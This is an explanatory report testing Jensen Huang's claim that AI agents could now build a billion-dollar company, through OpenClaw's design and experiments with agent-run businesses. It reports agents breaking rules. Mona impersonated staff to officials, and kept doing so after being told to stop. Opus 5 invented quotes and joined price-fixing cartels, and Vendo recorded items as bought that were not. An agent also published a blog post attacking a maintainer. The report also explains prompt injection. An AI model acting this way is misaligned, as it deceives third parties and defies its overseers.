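People often mention a prediction by Altman alongside Fridman's test. In an interview with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, Altman said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the first year there would be a one-person billion-dollar company. He was talking about valuations, since he also predicted "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations", according to Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024).

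Fridman's test puts an AI in charge of a company and lets it hire people, while Altman imagines a company run by one person with no employees. If Altman is right, AI can replace a company's employees, but it may still be useless as a founder. James Currier, an investor who expected three-person unicorns, told Confino that these companies would need founders prone to "a stroke of genius". Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website-design start-up Muse, thought that AI couldn't close a sale with a major client or choose the right design. On this view, the one remaining human does the work that would be the best evidence of general intelligence.

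Sutera also wanted "an asterisk" next to any founder who built such a company using contractors, who do the work but don't count as employees. People have been less strict in practice. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) counts Medvi, a seller of weight-loss drugs, as a one-person billion-dollar company based on $1.8 billion in expected sales. But two brothers run Medvi, and the figure is for sales rather than valuation. Drug Discovery and Development reports that outside firms handled the doctors, pharmacies and shipping.

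### A version that could be scored

Fridman's test would be much more informative if its rules specified in advance what he left open. The figures below are just one reasonable choice.

| | As Fridman asked it | A version that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Worth more than $1 billion | $1 million in total audited profit |
| Starting money | Not stated | $100,000 |
| Human help | "Some agents, some humans" | People may sign legal papers and do work that the agent pays for, but may not supply ideas or correct its plans |
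| How long it must last | Not stated | Still trading after two years |
| Attempts | Not stated | 100, all registered before they start |
| Type of business | The agent's choice | Drawn at random from a varied list |

The target has to be lower because billion-dollar companies are too rare for the test to measure a success rate. If an agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of building one, 100 attempts would most likely produce none, and researchers couldn't distinguish that agent from one with no chance. With a lower target, if 20 of the 100 companies succeed, the agent's true success rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and researchers can compare that with the rate for human founders on the same terms. The starting money would total $10 million, a small sum for a large AI company.

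Evaluators would need to log every hour people spent helping the agent and every decision they overruled. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time with an hour of help a month would be far more impressive than one that needed full-time supervision.

Two years is short for a company but very long in AI, and the model would be out of date well before the result came in. Letting the agent switch to newer models would solve that, but the score would then measure a series of models rather than any one of them. A six-month test would be quicker, but it would also pass Huang's app, which needs to last only a couple of months.

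## Which AI agents did Huang have in mind?

The claw in Huang's example would run on OpenClaw, which was four months old when the interview came out. Before he made the AGI claim, Huang had spent several minutes explaining why he thinks the software matters so much.

### A weekend project with five names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded a document-software company, started the project in November 2025. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after it, says he built it because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. He first published it as Warelay, then renamed it CLAWDIS and, in January 2026, Clawdbot, a play on Claude. Anthropic made a trademark complaint, so on 27 January the project became Moltbot, a reference to lobsters moulting. Three days later Steinberger settled on OpenClaw, because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

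OpenClaw became popular in the same week. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can "star" a project, much like bookmarking it. OpenClaw collected 60,000 stars in 72 hours, according to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*, and it had 247,000 by 2 March. Part of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January. People could read the agents' posts but couldn't join in.

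In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project. For a while the project depended on volunteers, who were struggling to keep up, according to Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. The foundation introduced itself in July, with ten full-time staff and funding from the University of Michigan, OpenAI and others. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions.

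By December 2026 the OpenClaw craze was over, but the project was still very active. According to Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026), US search interest had fallen far below its March peak by the end of August, when version 2.0 came out. That version had 933 contributors and added shared workspaces and permissions for teams. Another release followed in October (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026). Microsoft has built its own workplace agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology. Companies seem likely to matter more to OpenClaw's future than the hobbyists who made it famous.

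### How a claw does a job

Suppose a bakery owner asks her claw on WhatsApp for three flour quotes by Friday. *Agent loop*, in OpenClaw's official documentation, describes what the software does next.

OpenClaw first identifies which conversation the message belongs to. It then assembles the text that the language model will read, including standing instructions, descriptions of the agent's "skills" (folders of written advice on how to do particular jobs) and some background files. One of these files, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality and style, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab.

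OpenClaw sends all this to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The model might plan to check how much flour the bakery uses, find some mills and write to them. It first outputs a request to run a tool, such as one that opens last year's invoices. OpenClaw checks the request's format, then runs the tool. This loop of action and result may repeat dozens of times before the emails go out.

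The model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw has to supply any earlier information it needs. The agent keeps lasting information in plain text notes, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". If nobody writes down that one mill delivers only on Tuesdays, the agent won't have that information next month.

The agent can also start helpers, perhaps one for each mill. Each helper has its own conversation, and its final answer arrives in the main agent's conversation as if a user had typed it, according to *The Agent Loop*, a guide to the code. Helpers can start helpers of their own, so OpenClaw limits how deep the chain can go. OpenClaw can also pause a risky command until a person approves it.

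The mills may take days to reply. OpenClaw keeps running in the background and wakes the agent at regular intervals, so the agent can check the inbox on Thursday without a reminder. It then sends the quotes to the owner on WhatsApp. If a tool fails and the model stops without answering, OpenClaw can call the model once more and instruct it to report the failure and not claim success.

Claws have done real jobs of this kind. A developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, had his agent haggle with car dealers by email over several days and got $4,200 off the price, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. This is his own account of a single purchase, but such haggling is quite close to the selling on Fridman's list.

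### Where the ability comes from

OpenClaw relies on a language model to judge whether a mill's price is fair and to write a polite email asking for a better one. In *How OpenClaw Hit 350K Stars in 4 Months*, finisky writes that OpenClaw "isn't a new model" or a technical breakthrough in the usual sense. Some users call it "Claude with hands". freeCodeCamp dislikes the nickname, but it describes the division of labour fairly well, although the owner can swap Claude for another model.

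By storing notes and prompting the model at regular intervals, the software lets it work on a job for a week, which it couldn't do in a single chat. But OpenClaw will do the job badly with a weak model and much better with a strong one. If a claw amounted to AGI in March, most of the credit would belong to the companies that trained the models. A claw running on a December model should be a good deal more capable than the ones Huang was talking about.

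### "We've just reinvented the computer"

Huang made his case for agents about half an hour into the interview, using a thought experiment. He told Fridman that a language model needs access to your files to become a "digital worker", because they hold the facts. It also has to do research, because no model knows everything, and it has to use tools. To illustrate tool use, he imagined a humanoid robot in someone's house. He thought the robot was far more likely to use the microwave oven already in the kitchen, after reading the manual online, than to be built with fingers that beam out microwaves.

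Huang said that he had just described almost all of OpenClaw, and concluded that "we've just reinvented the computer". The comparison holds up fairly well. In OpenClaw, the language model takes the place of a computer's processor, the notes and files are the storage, the skills are a little like programs, and WhatsApp serves as the keyboard and screen. One big difference is that a language model may produce different results from the same instructions and data, whereas an ordinary processor will not. This matters a lot if the job is paying invoices.

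He also said he had shown a diagram of such a system two years earlier at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. At the time, he said, the models were not good enough and no open-source project was reliable enough for people to use.

This argument is in tension with the AGI claim he made almost an hour and a half later. Huang wanted agents to use tools and do research so that he wouldn't have to wait for an AI that was "universally smart". If he is right, agents can be very useful without being general, so the success of OpenClaw is only weak evidence that AGI has arrived.

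Huang also thought that OpenClaw had done for agents what ChatGPT did for generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The two are similar in that ChatGPT also became famous by making an existing kind of model easy to use. Fridman asked why OpenClaw had attracted more attention than Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Because consumers could reach it," Huang said. Consumers could message it from apps they already had, but setting it up was harder. One of the project's own maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't run a command line, where programmers type instructions as text. Simpler installation was one of the main aims of version 2.0, which came out five months after the interview.

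Later in the conversation Huang called OpenClaw "the iPhone of tokens", then extended the description to agents in general. He seems to have meant that agents are the product that will make ordinary people want tokens in large amounts. The flour job shows why they might, because each pass through the loop uses additional tokens. Huang also has a commercial interest in this view, since Nvidia sells the chips that generate tokens.

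### Was it the "fastest-growing application in history"?

Huang said this about the iPhone of tokens, and that it "went straight up". A narrower version of the claim is true, in that OpenClaw is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, with about 388,000 stars by 26 August. In early March it passed React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to become the site's most-starred software project. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had about 195,000 stars at the time, according to *OpenClaw Surpasses React as GitHub's Most-Starred Software Project*, a post by a company that sells OpenClaw hosting.

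But stars measure interest among programmers, while an application's growth is normally measured in users. ChatGPT, Huang's own comparison, had 100 million users about two months after its launch, by a widely quoted estimate. OpenClaw had 250,000 stars in March, more than three months after its launch, so it would have needed 400 users for every star to match that total. The hosting company reported just over 2 million weekly visitors in its post.

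The best evidence supporting Huang came later, in July, when the OpenClaw Foundation wrote that 4.5 million new claws were "being born every week". The foundation didn't explain how it counted them or how many were still running. One person can create many claws and abandon most of them, so the number of people using one as a working assistant could be much smaller. Growth in stars had also slowed by then, from about 350,000 in the project's first four and a half months to fewer than 40,000 in the next four and a half.

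The claim is probably false if it is about OpenClaw's users. Huang may have been thinking of all agents together, or of the tokens they use, but that would be harder to check, and he gave no figures.

### "Raising lobsters" in China

Huang had told Fridman that people in China were sending their claws out to find work. OpenClaw was certainly a craze there, and users called running an agent "raising lobsters", after its mascot. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the AI company Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and developers adapted it to run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Several local governments offered support for a new industry, and investors looked for shares that might gain from the "lobster trade".

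The national government was more nervous. In March, the month of the interview, it moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, partly because it feared that data could be leaked or deleted.

All this confirms that many people in China were setting up agents and that companies hoped to profit by selling to them, but not that the agents earned anything. Huang may have been repeating what he had seen or heard on a visit. The enthusiasm didn't last. By the end of August, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 was calling the lobster "快凉的", or about to go cold, in the headline *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

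### The security problem

A claw's access to its owner's email, files and passwords makes it both useful and dangerous. One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A fake flour mill could reply to the bakery with a price quote and a line telling the agent to forward the owner's bank details. The model receives both the owner's request and the mill's email as text, and it may follow the instructions in the email.

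Attackers can also get in through skills, because anyone can write and share one. According to the hosting company's post, researchers had found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, the project's sharing site, by early March. They also found more than 30,000 copies of OpenClaw that outsiders could reach over the internet.

Claws can also cause trouble without an attacker. One student discovered that his agent had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches, which he hadn't told it to do. Willison (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a charting library, rejected a code change from what appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. These agents showed some initiative, which a founder needs, but few owners would want them to speak for a company.

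Stricter settings would prevent some of this, but users complain when the maintainers tighten them. Steinberger told GitHub that balancing convenience against safety was "a hard game". Version 2.0 added stronger controls, but users still have to switch on the sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code.

### Nvidia's response and the two-of-three rule

Huang said that Nvidia "jumped on it right away" and sent security experts to help. The result was OpenShell, a confined environment that limits what an agent running in it can access. Nvidia also released NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw, OpenShell and Nvidia's open models with a single command. An owner can then keep everything on their own hardware and send nothing to an outside model provider.

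Huang summed up the approach as a rule that an agent may have at most two of three abilities at a time: accessing sensitive information, running code and communicating with the outside world.

The rule works best when outside communication is the missing power. An agent that can read the bakery's accounts and run code on them can't send them to a thief. If the agent has no sensitive information, an attacker can't steal any, but could still use the agent to send spam. Allowing access to sensitive information and outside communication is much less safe, because an agent that can read private email and write to strangers can give away a password without running any code. Huang added that Nvidia also restricts the two permitted powers according to each company's own access rules, and in this case safety depends mostly on those restrictions.

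The rule also weakens Huang's answer to Fridman. An agent running a technology company would need to write and run the product's code, deal with customers and handle their payment details, which takes all three powers. The owner could divide the work among several agents with two powers each, but they would have to share information, so a customer's card number could pass from the agent allowed to see it to the one allowed to send email. It would therefore be very hard for a claw that follows the rule to run even Huang's 50-cent app without human help.

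## Have AI agents started or run real companies?

By the time Huang said "it's now", AI agents had run a few vending machines, and the best of them made a little money. By December 2026, agents had also run a shop, a café and a few small online businesses, with mixed results. No agent is known to have founded a company worth close to a billion dollars.

### Vending machines in a simulation

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts agents in charge of businesses to see how the agents go wrong. It started in late 2024 with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, models at the time were bad at carrying out several actions in sequence. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, treated its bank account as hacked and tried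 to contact the FBI.

The newer version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, order stock and set prices. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive, and customers ask for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run takes many millions of tokens, more than a model can read at once, so an agent that keeps poor notes will lose track of its business.

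Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. In July, Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182, more than 20 times its starting money. That is roughly 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make. Andon Labs calculated that figure (about $206 a day for 302 days) rather than measuring it from human players, and an ordinary person might do much worse.

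Some of the money came from behaviour that would get a real company into trouble. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Claude Fable 5 had behaved similarly a month earlier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

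A simulated customer can't sue, so scores like these may overstate how well the same agent would do in a real market. It isn't clear that cheating raises scores, though. Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won. The best evidence that cheating does help comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than the Claude models before it and scored lower.

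### Vending machines in real offices

In 2025, Anthropic let Andon Labs set up a small automated store in its San Francisco office, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the result as close to success, but the store lost money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

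Other models did little better that summer. By August 2025, six models had run Andon Labs' seven vending machines and served more than 500 customers. Sales totaled just over $14,000, about $2,000 a machine, and none of the agents made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models and gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set goals and stop the careless pricing. The store became profitable and mostly stopped having weeks with negative margins, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It's hard to say how much the newer models helped, because people had also redesigned the system around them after watching it fail.

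A similar pair of agents faced a harsher test at The Wall Street Journal's office in late 2025. They started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters talked the shopkeeper agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt. The reporters were trying to break the system, which most customers don't do. But an app with billions of users, like the one Huang imagined, would attract plenty of people who do.

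*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying of vending that he doesn't "think humans can do much better". By June 2026, agents were harder to fool. Before a conference that month, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick another of his agents, Vendo, into buying guns and marijuana, and one of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper. Vendo refused, but it couldn't keep up with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson admitted that it gets "a bit overwhelmed" by many parallel tasks, which make up most of the work of running a company.

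### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, a few weeks after Huang's interview, Andon Labs opened two businesses that need staff. Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and started with $100,000. Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm and started with a little over $21,000.

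Both agents did much of what Fridman asked for. According to Lichtenberg, the café's agent posted job ads, read CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and the café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Luna hired two full-time workers and deals with suppliers. A clerk at the shop called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off.

By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below what its tokens cost. A reporter from SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and stock that resembled unwanted Christmas presents. The clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

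Mona's café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. By then less than $5,000 of its budget was left, mostly because of one-time setup costs. By November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days Mona's AI tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in, before rent, coffee and the baristas' pay.

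The losses don't prove that the agents are bad managers. Rents in both cities are high, plenty of new cafés fail with a human in charge, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. The particular mistakes are more revealing. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy that it wrote itself, and someone had to remind it, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports. Mona sent emails to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Told to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. (The "boomed" in that headline is hard to square with the café's accounts.)

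The agents were also not fully in charge. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna recommended the dismissal, but humans reviewed it and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

### Online businesses that an agent took over

A shop is in some ways an unfair test for software, since an agent can't do physical work such as wiping tables. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, gave its agents something closer to the company Fridman described. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small online business and try to double the business's revenue within six months. By November it had bought three businesses, and Steve, a network of agents, was running them.

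Monthly revenue at one of the three businesses had risen 127.7% since the purchase. Another was still 3% below where it started, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall provided these figures itself to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. The 127.7% rise is also hard to interpret without the starting revenue. If the first business was making $2,000 a month, for example, the agents added about $2,550 a month.

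Stanciuc also describes an ordinary management failure in which two agents kept passing a website update back and forth, because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. This is a small example of an agent system getting better at managing a team, which was on Fridman's list.

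This is probably the best evidence in Huang's favour, though it came nearly eight months after he spoke. It tests "grow" and "run" but not "start", because the human founders of these businesses had already found a product that people would pay for. A human owner at Skyfall still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. NextView, one of Skyfall's investors, wrote in its blog post *Beyond the Next Word* that people would also set up the initial systems, sign the legal papers and file the taxes.

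Skyfall got less encouraging results from an earlier simulation, published in late 2025, in which the player runs an amusement park. Human players did several times better than the leading agents.

### Can agents do work that people pay for?

An agent that can do most of a company's work cheaply has a big advantage as a founder, though a founder who can do none of it could still hire people. Two tests directly measure how much of that work agents can do, and their results differ widely.

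The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* identifies that agent as Manus and gives GPT-5's score as 1.7%.

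Eight months later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, completing about 39 projects, or one in six, to a professional standard. The previous leader was Opus 4.6, the strongest Claude model at the time of Huang's interview, with 4.17%, or about one project in 24, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The update by the index's makers, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, notes that the newer models also had better software around them, so the models alone may not account for the whole rise.

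GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers typical tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, about two and a half weeks before the interview came out. By the summer, Opus 5 led a variant of the test, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but the variant's scores aren't directly comparable with those percentages.

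In March, the best models matched professionals on about 80% of GDPval's tasks but only about 4% of the freelance projects. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets from supplied background material. The freelance projects are often visual and involve many files that all have to be right before a client will accept the work.

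Neither test provides much evidence about whether an agent can run a company, because in both, someone else has already decided what is worth making, found the customer and written the instructions. An agent with a high score could probably do the work of many of a company's employees. A low score on the freelance index is less of an obstacle to founding a company than it may seem, since an agent that can't make a good 3D model can pay someone $600 to do it.

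### Medvi, the two-person company

The most famous company in this debate in 2026 is Medvi, the weight-loss drug seller that Matthew Gallagher runs with his brother. In 2025, Medvi's profit margin was nearly three times that of its larger competitor Hims & Hers, which had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*.

If Medvi reached its projected 2026 sales of $1.8 billion, it would sell about 900 times as much per employee as Hims & Hers. Most of that gap exists because the doctors, pharmacists and shippers Medvi relies on are counted as other firms' staff. Gallagher did use AI in place of some employees, for jobs such as writing code and producing advertisements. But a company selling a drug in enormous demand could also have grown fast with human programmers and copywriters.

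The research firm Forrester wrote in *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* that Medvi's story "looks less promising upon deeper inspection". The US Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter in February 2026 about how its website described the drugs it sold.

Even if every figure is accurate, Medvi is evidence for Altman's prediction and not for Huang's claim. Gallagher chose the market, picked the partners and made the decisions, and the AI did work that he gave it.

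### Why an agent can't own a company

An AI agent running a company without a person like Gallagher would face legal obstacles long before the company reached a billion dollars. No country treats an AI as a legal person, so an agent can't own shares, sign a contract in its own name or employ anyone. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation has to be a human being. US rules also generally require banks to identify a real person who controls a company before opening an account for it.

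Liability may be the hardest problem, because suppliers, landlords and insurers all want somebody they can sue. If Mona's emails to the licensing office had broken the law, the authorities could have fined Andon Labs but couldn't have fined or imprisoned Mona.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company whose rules require it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. But many US states dissolve a company that has gone without members for a set period, often 90 days, and it isn't clear that courts would accept the arrangement.

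An owner can give an agent access to a company's accounts. Andon Labs began offering this as a product in September 2026. Its platform, Pion, connects an agent to email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser, and customers can join a waiting list to hand over a business. A human or a human-owned company remains legally responsible.

Paperwork needs a human signature however capable the AI is, so that requirement shouldn't count against Huang's claim. But in every trial so far with staff or substantial money, people also made the final decision on at least some business matters.

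### What agents had shown by March and by December

| | By 23 March 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending business | About $8,000 after a year (Opus 4.6) | $11,182 (Opus 5, July) |
| Real vending machines | Profitable at Anthropic, bankrupt at a newspaper | About as good as people, according to Petersson |
| Shops with staff | Not yet open | A shop and a café, both losing money |
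| Skyfall's online businesses | Not yet started | Revenue up 127.7% at one, down 3% at another |
| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 4.17% (Opus 4.6) | 16.1% (Fable 5) |
| Billion-dollar company founded by an agent | None known | None known |

The right-hand column probably understates what agents can do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since these results came out. The left-hand column is the relevant one for Huang's claim in March, when the most successful business an agent had demonstrably run was a vending machine that people kept stocked.

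### "It's a hypothetical"

When Huang again declared in September that AGI had been achieved, Roytburg asked Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whether OpenAI's Astra could build a billion-dollar company. Luria said it could in theory, but he regards the claim as "a hypothetical" until somebody sees such a business "built by one person with an AI model" or by an agent alone.

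Luria accepts that it could happen, and Huang also answered "Possible" when Fridman asked him to confirm what he meant, but they disagree about whether that is enough to say "achieved". Luria's standard is easier to meet because he would accept a human founder with an AI model. Medvi might meet it if its figures are accurate and he doesn't count the second brother and the contractors against it.

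The best reply to Luria is that an ability can exist before anyone has used it. Companies also take time to grow. Even Instagram, which grew unusually fast, was about 18 months old when Facebook agreed to buy it. OpenClaw was only four months old when Huang spoke, so the lack of a billion-dollar company by then is almost no evidence about whether agents could build one.

That reply gets weaker as time passes, and it fits Huang's own example poorly. He imagined an app that becomes a craze and dies within months, and more than eight months passed between the interview and early December. People created millions of claws in that time. Most were surely never meant to found a company, and nobody knows how many were. If 100,000 people had made serious, independent attempts and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 3 in 100,000, because any higher chance would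 have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Even 100,000 failures would not disprove Huang's claim, because they would be consistent with a one-in-100,000 chance of success, and an app with those odds is still "not out of the question". We therefore learn very little from the claim about what an agent can do, and it would have been nearly as safe to make about much weaker AI.

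Agents haven't yet tried to build the kind of company Huang described, but their results with smaller businesses offer some evidence. They have run a profitable vending machine and one online business that grew quickly under a human owner, but they have been struggling with the café. Petersson, who is more optimistic about agents than most people, told Fortune in June that AI was about two years from being able to run something like Walmart. An app is much easier than Walmart, so he and Huang could both be right, but Petersson was predicting a future ability, while Huang said "now".

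## How has Huang's use of the word AGI changed since 2023?

In November 2023, Huang expected AGI within five years, and he was judging it by performance on exams rather than the ability to run a company. Two years later he said that AI had already reached AGI. He repeated the claim in 2026, though he rarely meant quite the same thing by it.

### Two forecasts about tests

At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Huang whether he expected AGI within ten years. Huang said it depended on the definition, but that he thought "the answer is yes", according to Business Insider. He defined AGI as software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human". Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* quotes the definition in full.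 Huang thought AI would manage this within five years, or by November 2028.

This is a modest standard, because an AI could be "fairly competitive" while scoring slightly lower than the people it is compared with, and those people are normal humans, not experts. Like Legg's definition, it is based on thinking ability, although Huang didn't name any of the tests.

According to the Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*, Huang also said that AI was already very good at perception, but "We can't reason yet." Asked how long reasoning would take, he answered "We'll see" and noted that nearly everybody was working on it. His five-year forecast therefore relied on an advance that nobody had yet made, which made it bolder than it looks today.

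Three months later, on 1 March 2024, Huang spoke at an economics conference at Stanford University. He again gave a five-year timeline, but for a much harder test. He guessed that if people listed "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and gave the list to the computer industry, AI would "do well on every single one", Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI could pass most human tests* reports. Stanford's account, SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, adds that he included highly specialised medical licensing exams, and that AI could already pass the exams for lawyers.

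Huang wasn't sure whether any of this would amount to a machine that thinks like a person. He said people would first have to agree on what that means, because "you need to know what the definition of success is". This is a sensible engineer's answer, since you can't predict when you will reach a goal without defining it.

### "We're already there"

On 6 November 2025, Huang sat on a panel in London at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit with five other winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose research on neural networks led to today's language models. The moderator, Madhumita Murgia, asked how many years it would take to build a machine with intelligence equivalent to a human's, "or even a clever animal like an octopus".

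Huang said that "we have enough general intelligence" to produce many useful applications in the coming years, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. When Murgia asked when this would happen, he said that people were already doing it. He added, "I think one, we're already there", and "the other part of the answer is it doesn't matter", because it was by then "a bit of an academic question". When she checked that his answer was also "now", he said "Yeah", then added, "You decide. Right?"

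Huang's use of "enough" made his answer address an easier question than the one Murgia had asked, because AI can be useful long before it matches a person. Earlier in the same discussion he had said that "we still have a lot of technology to develop yet". That is hard to reconcile with "already there" if he meant human-level intelligence, but not if he meant usefulness.

Other panellists took the question more literally. LeCun, then at Meta, said that AI was still missing something big and that nobody had a robot nearly as smart as a cat. Hinton said "we're not there yet", but thought that within 20 years a machine would win every debate with a human. The Singju Post's transcript seems to mix up some of the speakers. For example, it credits Bengio with the remark that human-level AI won't be "an event", while PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* credits LeCun.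 But PYMNTS gives Huang's answer in almost the same words as the transcript, so there is little doubt about what he said.

The London panel is the best candidate for an earlier AGI declaration that Roytburg mentioned but didn't identify. Roytburg wrote in September 2026 that Huang had declared AGI twice before, but named only the Fridman interview, describing it as "the last time". The other declaration must therefore have come before March 2026. This is consistent with TechSpot's report that September's declaration was Huang's second of the year.

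### "God AI"

Two months after the panel, Huang talked about "God AI", which he was sure nobody had built. He was speaking on the technology podcast No Priors, in an episode dated 8 January (*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble"*, 2026). "I guess someday we will have God AI," he said, but he put that day "on biblical scales" and then "galactic scales", PC Gamer reports. PC Gamer takes "God AI" to mean a single model that does everything.

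News sites gave the same remarks nearly opposite headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* and Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says “God AI” could exist someday*. Each is partly right, because Huang accepted that such an AI was possible in principle but didn't expect it this decade and saw no researchers with a reasonable ability to build it.

God AI is closer to superintelligence, or to something beyond it, than to AGI in the usual loose sense of AI about as capable as an ordinary adult. But the remark helps explain how Huang could speak so calmly of AGI as already achieved. He seems to have given the awe-inspiring parts of the idea a separate name, so that "AGI" could refer to something much more ordinary.

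By March he was willing to apply the word to agents that might build a billion-dollar company, the measure that Fridman had suggested.

### "For many tasks"

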